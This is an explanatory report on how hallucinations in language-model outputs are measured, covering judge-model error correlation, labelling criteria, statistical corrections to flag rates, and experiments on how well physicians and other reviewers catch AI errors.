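Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones when choosing between pairs of responses. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Using different models therefore reduces this correlation but doesn't eliminate it.

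The three leading judges in RuVerBench seem to fit this pattern. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a percentage of all the errors either makes, the correlation between their errors is roughly 0.2. If each judge misses 20% of faults, about 7% would then get past both, so a second judge from another family can still be worth paying for.

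Repeated samples from one judge are much less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) reported in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on a set of difficult comparisons. A jury of five samples from Qwen3 1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single sample, but that judge was a poor candidate for voting because a coin toss would get about 50%. The repeated-sample juries taken together give better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by about eight points on these comparisons, while those that allowed for correlation were off by less than one.

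Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. All these correlations cover errors in general, including false alarms, and mostly come from tasks other than detecting hallucinations, so they are only a rough guide to how often two judges would miss the same invented figure.

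## Human-labelled test sets and how detectors are scored

Measuring a detector's error rates requires knowing which outputs are faulty, even if the detector itself needs no reference answers. Having people check every output is slow, so researchers usually start with a set of questions that have known answers. A model answers the questions, and a program or judge model labels each output by comparing it with the reference answer. Researchers then score the detector against these labels, without giving it the reference answers.

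The rules for this comparison vary. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, an October 2026 study by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues at the University of Helsinki, lists the rules used for several well-known detectors. Some developers accept an answer if its word overlap with the reference scores above 0.3, while others require 0.5, or an embedding similarity of 0.9. For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each one meant the same as the expected answer. None of these rules requires checking whether the rest of the answer is true.

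### Two criteria behind one label

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the criterion:

| Answer | Faithful to the reference? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | No | Yes |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | No | No |
| Lyon | No | No |

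Valjakka and colleagues define the two criteria formally. An answer gets the label 1, for a hallucination, under these conditions:

faithfulness: R ⊭ c for at least one claim c

factual correctness: R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false, for at least one claim c

R is the reference, ⊨ means "supports", ⊭ means "does not support" and ¬c is the opposite of c. The criteria give different results only when a correct answer adds something true that the reference lacks, like the Seine or the library's opening date.

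To find out which criterion automatic labels follow, the researchers had three small open models each answer the same 300 questions from three public test sets, giving 900 question-answer pairs. One person labelled all the pairs for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference didn't settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271, for a kappa of 0.808. The first person labelled 45% of the 900 answers as containing a hallucination.

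### One change to the judge's prompt

Seven judge models then labelled the same answers with different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support. Under the correctness prompt, a detail missing from the reference counted as a hallucination only if it was false. These are the results for Mistral 7B's answers, of which 147 were sound and 153 faulty. The arrows run from the faithfulness prompt to the correctness prompt.

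| Judge | Kappa with the human labels | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 → 0.62 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 → 0.63 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 → 0.60 | 72 → 23 | 19 → 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 → 0.50 | 60 → 15 | 33 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 → 0.43 | 89 → 34 | 28 → 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 → 0.22 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

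With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers. This was arguably correct under the prompt's wording, since a short reference rarely supports everything in a full sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same wording more loosely, so its labels hardly changed. Judges of similar strength can therefore produce very different labels if the prompt's criterion is unclear. With the correctness prompt, Llama 3 8B became too lenient and missed most of the faulty answers, even though it had passed a simple test of the rule.

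The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers wrote a short correctness prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, then ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers. Both correctness prompts reached a kappa above 0.7, while the faithfulness prompts scored 0.41 and 0.31. This is good evidence that the gap came from the criterion.

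In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol cut sound answers down to their core only by deleting words. On the 138 answers that passed a human check, GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate with the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%, so extra detail had caused more than half of the false alarms.

The older automatic methods did worse than a well-instructed judge. An entailment model, which labelled an answer as a hallucination unless the reference implied it, made 474 errors on the 900 answers. Of these, 468 were false alarms, covering 94% of the sound answers. Two overlap measures, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, reached kappas of only 0.32 to 0.49, even with thresholds chosen to match the human labels.

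The entailment model's 468 "errors" are errors only if the aim is factual correctness. A council that wants its summary to contain nothing beyond the library report would use the faithfulness criterion instead. The study also used small models, short references and English questions, so its error rates may not apply to long answers from current models. All the comparisons rely on the labels of one person, who disagreed with the second annotator on about one answer in ten. A length limit cut off 29% of the answers, and on those GPT-5-mini's kappa with the correctness prompt was 0.53, compared with 0.80 on complete answers. Agreement also fell as complete answers got longer, which suggests that long outputs are harder to label in general.

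### How overlap labels inflated detectors' scores

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It then combines that series' share of the answer with its share of the reference, just as F1 combines precision and recall. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, then

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

With a threshold of 0.3, any such answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. But "The library opened in 1912" scores 0.8 against the reference "The library opened in 1911", so it counts as correct.

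Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested what this does to detectors' scores. They used the answers of two small models to three sets of questions, and labelled each answer once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives the average AUROC of three detectors with each kind of label. (EigenScore measures how much the activations differ across several answers.)

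| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, overlap labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels | Mistral 7B, overlap labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 72.5% | 73.7% | 57.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 75.1% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
| EigenScore | 76.3% | 68.6% | 81.7% | 65.6% |

Overlap labels made all three detectors look better on Mistral's answers, but only EigenScore look better on Llama's. The largest fall was for perplexity on one set of Mistral's answers, from 85.2% to 58.4%. This is a fall of 27 points, or 31% of the original score. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.

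Answer length probably explains the inflation. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether they were right or wrong, so a detector could do well just by rating long answers as high-risk. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, the 85.2% AUROC rose to 96.4%.

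Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so length isn't only an artefact. When the models received five example answers first, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 72% for Llama and 71% for Mistral, compared with 77% and 73% for semantic entropy. Anyone who proposes a more complicated detector should therefore show that it outperforms answer length.

Label errors that have nothing to do with a detector's scores have the opposite effect. Let a be the share of outputs labelled faulty that really are faulty, and b the share of outputs labelled sound that are in fact faulty. Then

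measured AUROC = 50% + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 50%)

For GPT-5-mini's labels of Mistral's answers in the Helsinki study, a − b is about 0.50 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.63 with the correctness prompt. A detector with a true AUROC of 85% would appear to score 68% or 72%, respectively. A published score can be too high or too low, depending on whether the label errors follow the same pattern as the detector's scores.

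The evidence that judge labels are better than overlap labels is strong, but its size is uncertain. On 200 answers that three people had labelled, the judge's agreement score was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. However, the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these numbers don't describe ordinary answers. (ROUGE-L mostly missed errors in the Helsinki study, where the best thresholds were only 0.03 to 0.07. At 0.3, most of its errors are false alarms.)

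Even with a judge, researchers have to decide how to label "I don't know". Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination, *OpenHalDet* leaves abstentions out of its comparison, and *CHORD* (2026), which presents a new detector, counts them as sound. *CHORD* also gives its judge a list of acceptable true answers and known wrong ones, so its labels still depend on references.

### When models dispute human labels

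Human labels can be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two older sets of news summaries that experts had labelled for faithfulness to the article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each checked every summary for unsupported text. Two human adjudicators then reviewed cases where the two models and the old label didn't all agree, up to 100 per set.

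| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed | 41 | 242 |
| Adjudicated | 41 | 100 |
| Both models against the old label | 21 | 63 |
| Adjudicators sided with the models | 15 (71%) | 55 (87%) |

With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%. On SummEval, the gains were about four points for Gemini and two for GPT-5 Mini, but these are extrapolations because nobody judged the other 142 disputes.

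The old labels probably do contain mistakes, since the adjudicators had specific passages to compare with the article, but the study likely overstates how many. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they applied their own definitions of hallucination. They also saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a wrong explanation can still persuade a reader. If they still disagreed after discussion, the case was settled by a majority vote in which the two models had two of the five votes. The adjudicators didn't recheck summaries on which both models agreed with the old label, so any error common to all three remained.

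A fairer design would hide the models' verdicts and reasons from the adjudicators and include some undisputed summaries. The council could do this with little extra work by mixing flagged and unflagged summaries before anyone rereads them.

### Correcting a flag rate

A team without reference answers can still estimate how often its outputs are faulty. Counting flags isn't enough, because some flags are wrong and some faults go unflagged. If r is the true share of faulty outputs, c the share of them that the detector catches, and a the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags, then

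flag rate = r × c + (1 − r) × a

Solving for r gives

r = (flag rate − a) / (c − a)

The detector in the earlier worked example catches 80% of faulty summaries, wrongly flags 10% of sound ones and flags 13.5% of all summaries. The estimated share of faulty summaries is therefore (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%, so the raw flag rate is nearly three times the estimate.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval. The interval matters because small errors in the inputs can change the result a lot. The corrected failure rate would be 7.6% if the true false-alarm rate were 8%, but 2.2% if the true false-alarm rate were 12%.

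A team has to measure c and a on outputs that people have labelled. Suppose it has 100 faulty and 100 sound labelled outputs, and the detector has scored 1,000 new summaries. The 95% interval for the share of new summaries that are faulty then runs from zero to about 14%, which is hardly informative. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more sound outputs would narrow the interval most. But checking 200 of the new summaries by hand would give an interval of about 2% to 8% without using the detector.

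Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is better than one made by hand-checking the same number of outputs directly. If a detector is equally accurate on faulty and sound outputs and 5% of outputs are faulty, it must be right about 96% of the time, according to their formula. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

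Lee and colleagues show that a detector's error rates can be measured once and reused for other models, even if those models fail more or less often, provided that c and a stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that c and a often change from one model to another. On biology questions, c − a for one judge was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Reusing error rates across models then made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

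The Helsinki data show the same problem. In the four-prompt experiment, GPT-5-mini with the long correctness prompt wrongly flagged 6.5% of Gemma's sound answers but 21% of Mistral's. It flagged 53% of all Mistral's answers, while the true share of faulty answers was 51%. Correcting the 53% with the error rates from Gemma's answers gives 62%, which is further from 51% than the raw flag rate. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring c − a separately for each model before relying on any correction.

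### What a clean sample shows

If a person checks n random outputs and finds no failures, the true failure rate r may still be above zero. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is therefore about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By this rule, 60 clean outputs suggest a failure rate below 5%, and 300 suggest one below 1%.

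*Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a medical newsletter that uses a language model to summarise clinical trials. One person compared 30 summaries with the original abstracts on seven points. The paper calls hallucinations rare, and there were none about the patients, the treatment, blinding or placebos. But with only 30 summaries, the upper limit on the hallucination rate for each of those four points is still about 10%. There were two errors about what the treatment was compared with, and the upper limit for that point is about 20%.

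The rule also assumes that the person checking notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the search for harm was before interpreting a count of zero. If the person notices only 80% of failures, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), or 12.5% for 30 clean summaries. The sample also has to include outputs that the detector passed, since checking only the outputs it flagged can't reveal what it missed.

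### Combining hand labels with detector scores

A team that checks a random sample by hand can also use the detector's verdicts on the other outputs to sharpen the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways of doing this. One of them, prediction-powered inference, has a tuned version with a simple formula:

estimate = h + λ(F − f)

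Here h is the share of the hand-checked sample that is faulty, f is the share of that sample that the detector flags, and F is the share of all the other outputs that it flags. The weight λ determines how much the detector's verdicts count.

Suppose that 12 of 200 hand-checked summaries are faulty (6%), and that the detector flags 32 of the 200 (16%) but 13.5% of the summaries that weren't hand-checked. The hand-checked sample has a higher share of flagged summaries, so it probably has a slightly higher share of faulty ones too. With λ at 0.28, the estimate falls from 6% to 5.3%.

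When the detector has scored far more outputs than people have checked, the best weight is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty minus the share of passed outputs that are faulty. In the worked example, that is 29.6% − 1.2%, or about 0.28. The choice matters, as these approximate 95% margins show for 200 random hand checks, a true failure rate of 5% and a very large number of detector verdicts:

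| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Hand checks alone | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±6.1 points |
| Combined estimate, λ = 1 | ±4.3 points |
| Combined estimate, λ = 0.28 | ±2.7 points |

Giving this mediocre detector full weight is worse than ignoring it, but with the right weight it helps a little, about as much as checking 250 summaries instead of 200. A detector that caught 95% of faults and wrongly flagged only 1% of sound outputs would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the untuned version (λ = 1) is always more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction, and that no method can be more precise than the tuned version without further assumptions.

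The combined estimate requires the hand-checked sample to be drawn at random from the outputs being evaluated. If the council reuses last year's hand labels after switching to a model that fails more often, the result will be biased even if the detector's error rates haven't changed. The council would need to hand-check a fresh sample from the new model.

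## Experiments with human reviewers

A hand-checked sample gives the right failure rate only if the person checking notices the failures. The common practice of having someone read each output before it is used also depends on that person noticing errors. Experimenters can measure how well such review works by showing reviewers outputs with known errors and counting how many they fix.

### Physicians editing drafted replies

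Biro and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors, which were in four of the drafts. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

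In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use.

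Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the facts. This matters for hospitals because *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians there edited nearly all the drafts they used.

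Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the share of faulty drafts. It also can't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made in replies they wrote themselves. And with only four errors, the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

### Cardiologists working with a model

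A randomised trial in cardiology had a much more encouraging result. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system, and one without. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged both assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and found important content missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

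The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination by AMIE in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't mention, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O’Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, but their evidence is the cardiologists' own reports, which can't include the hallucinations the cardiologists missed.

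As a rough estimate from the published figures, the cardiologists caught between one-third and all of AMIE's significant hallucinations, assuming that the specialists found every significant error. The cardiologists reported significant hallucinations in seven cases, and 14 assisted assessments still contained a significant error of some kind. They caught all the hallucinations if none of those 14 errors was a hallucination they had missed, but only 7 of 21 if all were, which is no better than the physicians did with the drafted replies. The trial is good evidence that cardiologists made fewer errors with AMIE than without it, but it doesn't establish how well they detected AMIE's errors.

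The two studies also differed in ways that could affect how many errors people catch. The primary care physicians received a finished reply, while the cardiologists had to complete their own detailed assessment. The cardiologists were working within their specialty, though on unusually complex cases. They also had the original scans and test data, while AMIE had only text reports. In one case, AMIE wrote that two measurements of a patient's heart function contradicted each other, but a cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had been treated between the tests.

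Expertise and access to records can't explain everything, since 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error in the ketoacidosis case even though the child had textbook signs. Time may also have mattered. Biro and colleagues mention workload and fatigue as possible causes, and the cardiologists reported that AMIE saved them time in half the cases and slowed them down in 19%. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which matter most.

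Human review can work very well in some settings. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a study in which human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to spot than fluent but false statements, particularly for someone who knows what the speaker said.

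### Wrong advice and automation bias

Automation bias could explain why the physicians accepted faulty drafts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for it directly. The trial gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, with the option of consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One randomly chosen group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

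NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and that those who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel reports that their scores were 14 percentage points below the 84.9% scored by the group with error-free advice. Patel attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice. The flawed advice may have misled the physicians who received it, but they also lacked the good advice that the other group received.

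*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy to well below its unaided baseline. The same review reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

Experience helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

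| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These suggestions were simulated and concerned images, not text from a language model, so the percentages don't apply to reviewing summaries. But even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

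The course on AI didn't make the 44 physicians immune to bad advice. It may have helped, but the trial couldn't show this because it had no untrained group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial of another remedy, which is to show physicians the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. In March 2026, the university was recruiting 50 physicians for the trial.

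### Full text, passages or an explanation

The material that software shows next to an answer can make errors easier or harder to catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from wildlife conservation articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

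Overall accuracy was similar, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation. But the groups made different kinds of mistakes. If *m* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = 0.3 × (2m − 1)

With explanations, people accepted 86.5% of all answers, so *m* is about 60%. They therefore caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation:

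| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct verdict | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at about 95% compared with 90% for the group with the full article, but it would still have caught the fewest errors. Anyone testing a review process should therefore report how many faulty outputs reviewers catch as well as their overall accuracy.

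The passages saved reviewers time without making them miss more errors, but led them to reject more correct answers. For answers that were lists or summaries, reviewers were most accurate with the full article, although its advantage over the passages could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may leave out something the reviewer needs.

The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that "a different AI" would check whether the answer was correct. People therefore had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. The explanation group also couldn't open the article. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that explanations which present evidence may reduce overreliance, because readers can spot inconsistencies or information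 taken out of context. For the library summary, quoting the report's sentence about evening visits would probably be safer than showing an argument for why 23% is right.

### Search results beside an answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested how search results affect people's ratings of answer accuracy. Each of 560 participants rated nine answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third group had to run a search themselves.

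| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches both lowered the ratings of false answers, but only people who searched for themselves also rated genuine answers higher. The rating gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches.

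Even so, the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so many people would probably have accepted them. The questions also suited this method, since about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. People who saw search results rated the model less favourably overall, which gives companies a commercial reason not to show the results.

### Highlighting suspect passages

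A detector can direct a reviewer's attention by colouring sentences that may be wrong. In an early test, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked 120 people to compare cars using answers from GPT-3. The software highlighted a measurement in red if GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less. In a task where the first answer was often wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, compared with 53% with red highlighting and 58% when the software also marked high-confidence numbers in green.

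The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask a follow-up question. However, the experimenters had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first question of that task, so the red marks coincided with mistakes more often than they would in ordinary use.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested highlighting with a newer model. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using responses from GPT-5 that often contained a planted error. They could open the original documents at any time.

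| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours plus explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful even though it didn't improve their answers. They also opened the documents less often with explanations than with two colours alone (9 times per 20 responses, compared with 12), although the evidence for this difference is weak. Some said the explanations let them answer immediately.

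GPT-5 was also the detector. It flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, but detectors do much worse on natural errors. To test the effect of wrong highlights, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half the responses in a final round. People answered 78.6% of the questions about those responses correctly, compared with 90.0% for the rest. The two halves contained different questions, so this is only tentative evidence that wrong highlights mislead people.

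### Designing a review

These experiments suggest several ways to organise a review, but they directly compare few of them:

| Design choice | Tested against an alternative? |
|---|---|
| Judge the output before seeing the machine's verdict | Yes, in related tasks, with mixed results |
| Use two reviewers instead of one | No, though Williams and colleagues used two |
| Read every output, a sample or only flagged outputs | No |
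| Plant errors to measure the reviewers | No, though experimenters do this routinely |
| Check facts, omissions and constraints separately | No, though Williams and colleagues asked separate questions about facts and omissions |

*VArify* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by delaying it or asking for their own judgment first. Earlier studies cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that such measures reduced overreliance but didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the machine.

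*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) points to a similar trade-off. Some participants saw a model's two best answers to a question, while others answered smaller parts of the question without seeing them. When the model was right, participants who saw its answers were 25 points more accurate. When it was wrong, there was no clear difference between the groups, so hiding the answers did not clearly help people catch errors.

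A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to judge first and see the detector's results afterwards. The council's clerk could mark doubtful claims in the summary, then check it again with the detector's highlights on. This would keep the benefit of highlighting and give the clerk a chance to notice errors the detector missed, but it takes more time.

The results for the drafted replies suggest how much a second reviewer might help. An error that 13 of the 20 physicians missed would get past both reviewers in 41% of all possible pairs. The child's ketoacidosis, which 15 missed, would get past both in 55%. A second independent reviewer would therefore help, but about half of these errors would still get through. The benefit would probably be smaller if the second reviewer saw the first one's approval, since people may defer to a colleague as well as to a machine.

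In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), two doctors reviewed each summary independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a senior doctor available if needed. This is a sensible procedure for a study, but the researchers didn't test how many errors one doctor would have missed.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and a detector flags 135, of which 40 are faulty. Suppose a reviewer catches a third of the faulty summaries they read, like the average physician in the message study. The reviewer would catch about 17 by reading all 1,000 summaries and about 13 by reading only the 135 flagged ones. Reading a random sample of 100 would catch only one or two, so sampling gives little protection, though it is useful for estimating the failure rate.

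Reading only flagged summaries might work even better than this suggests. About 30% of them are faulty, the same share as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where people with the full article caught 74% of errors. At that rate, the reviewer would catch about 30 of the 40 faulty summaries. If rare errors make people less vigilant, a detector could help by raising the share of faulty summaries among those they read. But the two experiments used different tasks and people, so this needs to be tested directly.

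**Planted errors.** The council could estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to some summaries and removing those summaries before publication. If a clerk catches 26 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 80%. If the clerk also finds 13 summaries with real errors in the same period, the estimated total is 13/0.65, or 20. This estimate will be wrong if planted errors are easier or harder to notice than real ones. Planting errors might also make reviewers more vigilant, but none of these experiments tested that.

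**Separate passes.** A reader who checks each sentence of a summary may never notice what is missing. O´Kane and colleagues report that omissions caused most errors in AI-drafted clinical notes, and that they may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise an absence. Williams and colleagues asked their reviewers separately about inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions in each part of a summary. They found inaccuracies in 10% of GPT-4's summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. (Many of the hallucinations were guesses at words that someone had removed to protect patients' privacy, so the 42% probably overstates the rate in ordinary use.)

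For the library report, the clerk could list the main findings before reading the summary, then check that the summary includes them. Next, the clerk could compare every claim in the summary with the report. This order makes the clerk more likely to notice if the summary leaves out an unsafe roof.

### People checking constraints

The reviewers in these experiments weren't asked to check whether an output followed an instruction's constraints, so their miss rates may not apply to broken instructions. A recommendation in the library summary may be easier to catch than a wrong percentage, because the clerk doesn't need to consult the report. But the clerk has to remember the instruction while reading, and could easily mistake "Sunday opening deserves a trial" for an ordinary remark.

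The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues and Peng and colleagues, who compared human annotators with judge models. The annotators did well when the requirements were clear, but they were checking specific requirements for a test set. A clerk approving a summary also has to think about its facts, its tone and the deadline.

The council could run a simple, useful trial by giving several clerks the same summaries, some with a planted recommendation. Half the clerks would check the summaries using the original instruction, and half would use a checklist. A program would count the words and bullet points for both groups, so the clerks would only have to check the constraint that requires judgment.

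## Deployed systems and reported failures

Unlike researchers who plant errors, a company that runs a chatbot doesn't know where the errors are, so it has to estimate how often its users receive wrong answers.

### How OpenAI grades ordinary conversations

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had several models answer them with web browsing available. A grading model, which could also search the web, then extracted the factual claims from each answer and marked major and minor errors. The results come from the accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

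| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main, the faster model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made roughly one faulty claim for every three responses, but only about one response in 21 had a major error. The last column helps rule out that a model made fewer errors simply by saying less. GPT-5 Thinking made nearly as many correct claims as o3. GPT-5 main made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so shorter answers may explain a small part of its improvement.

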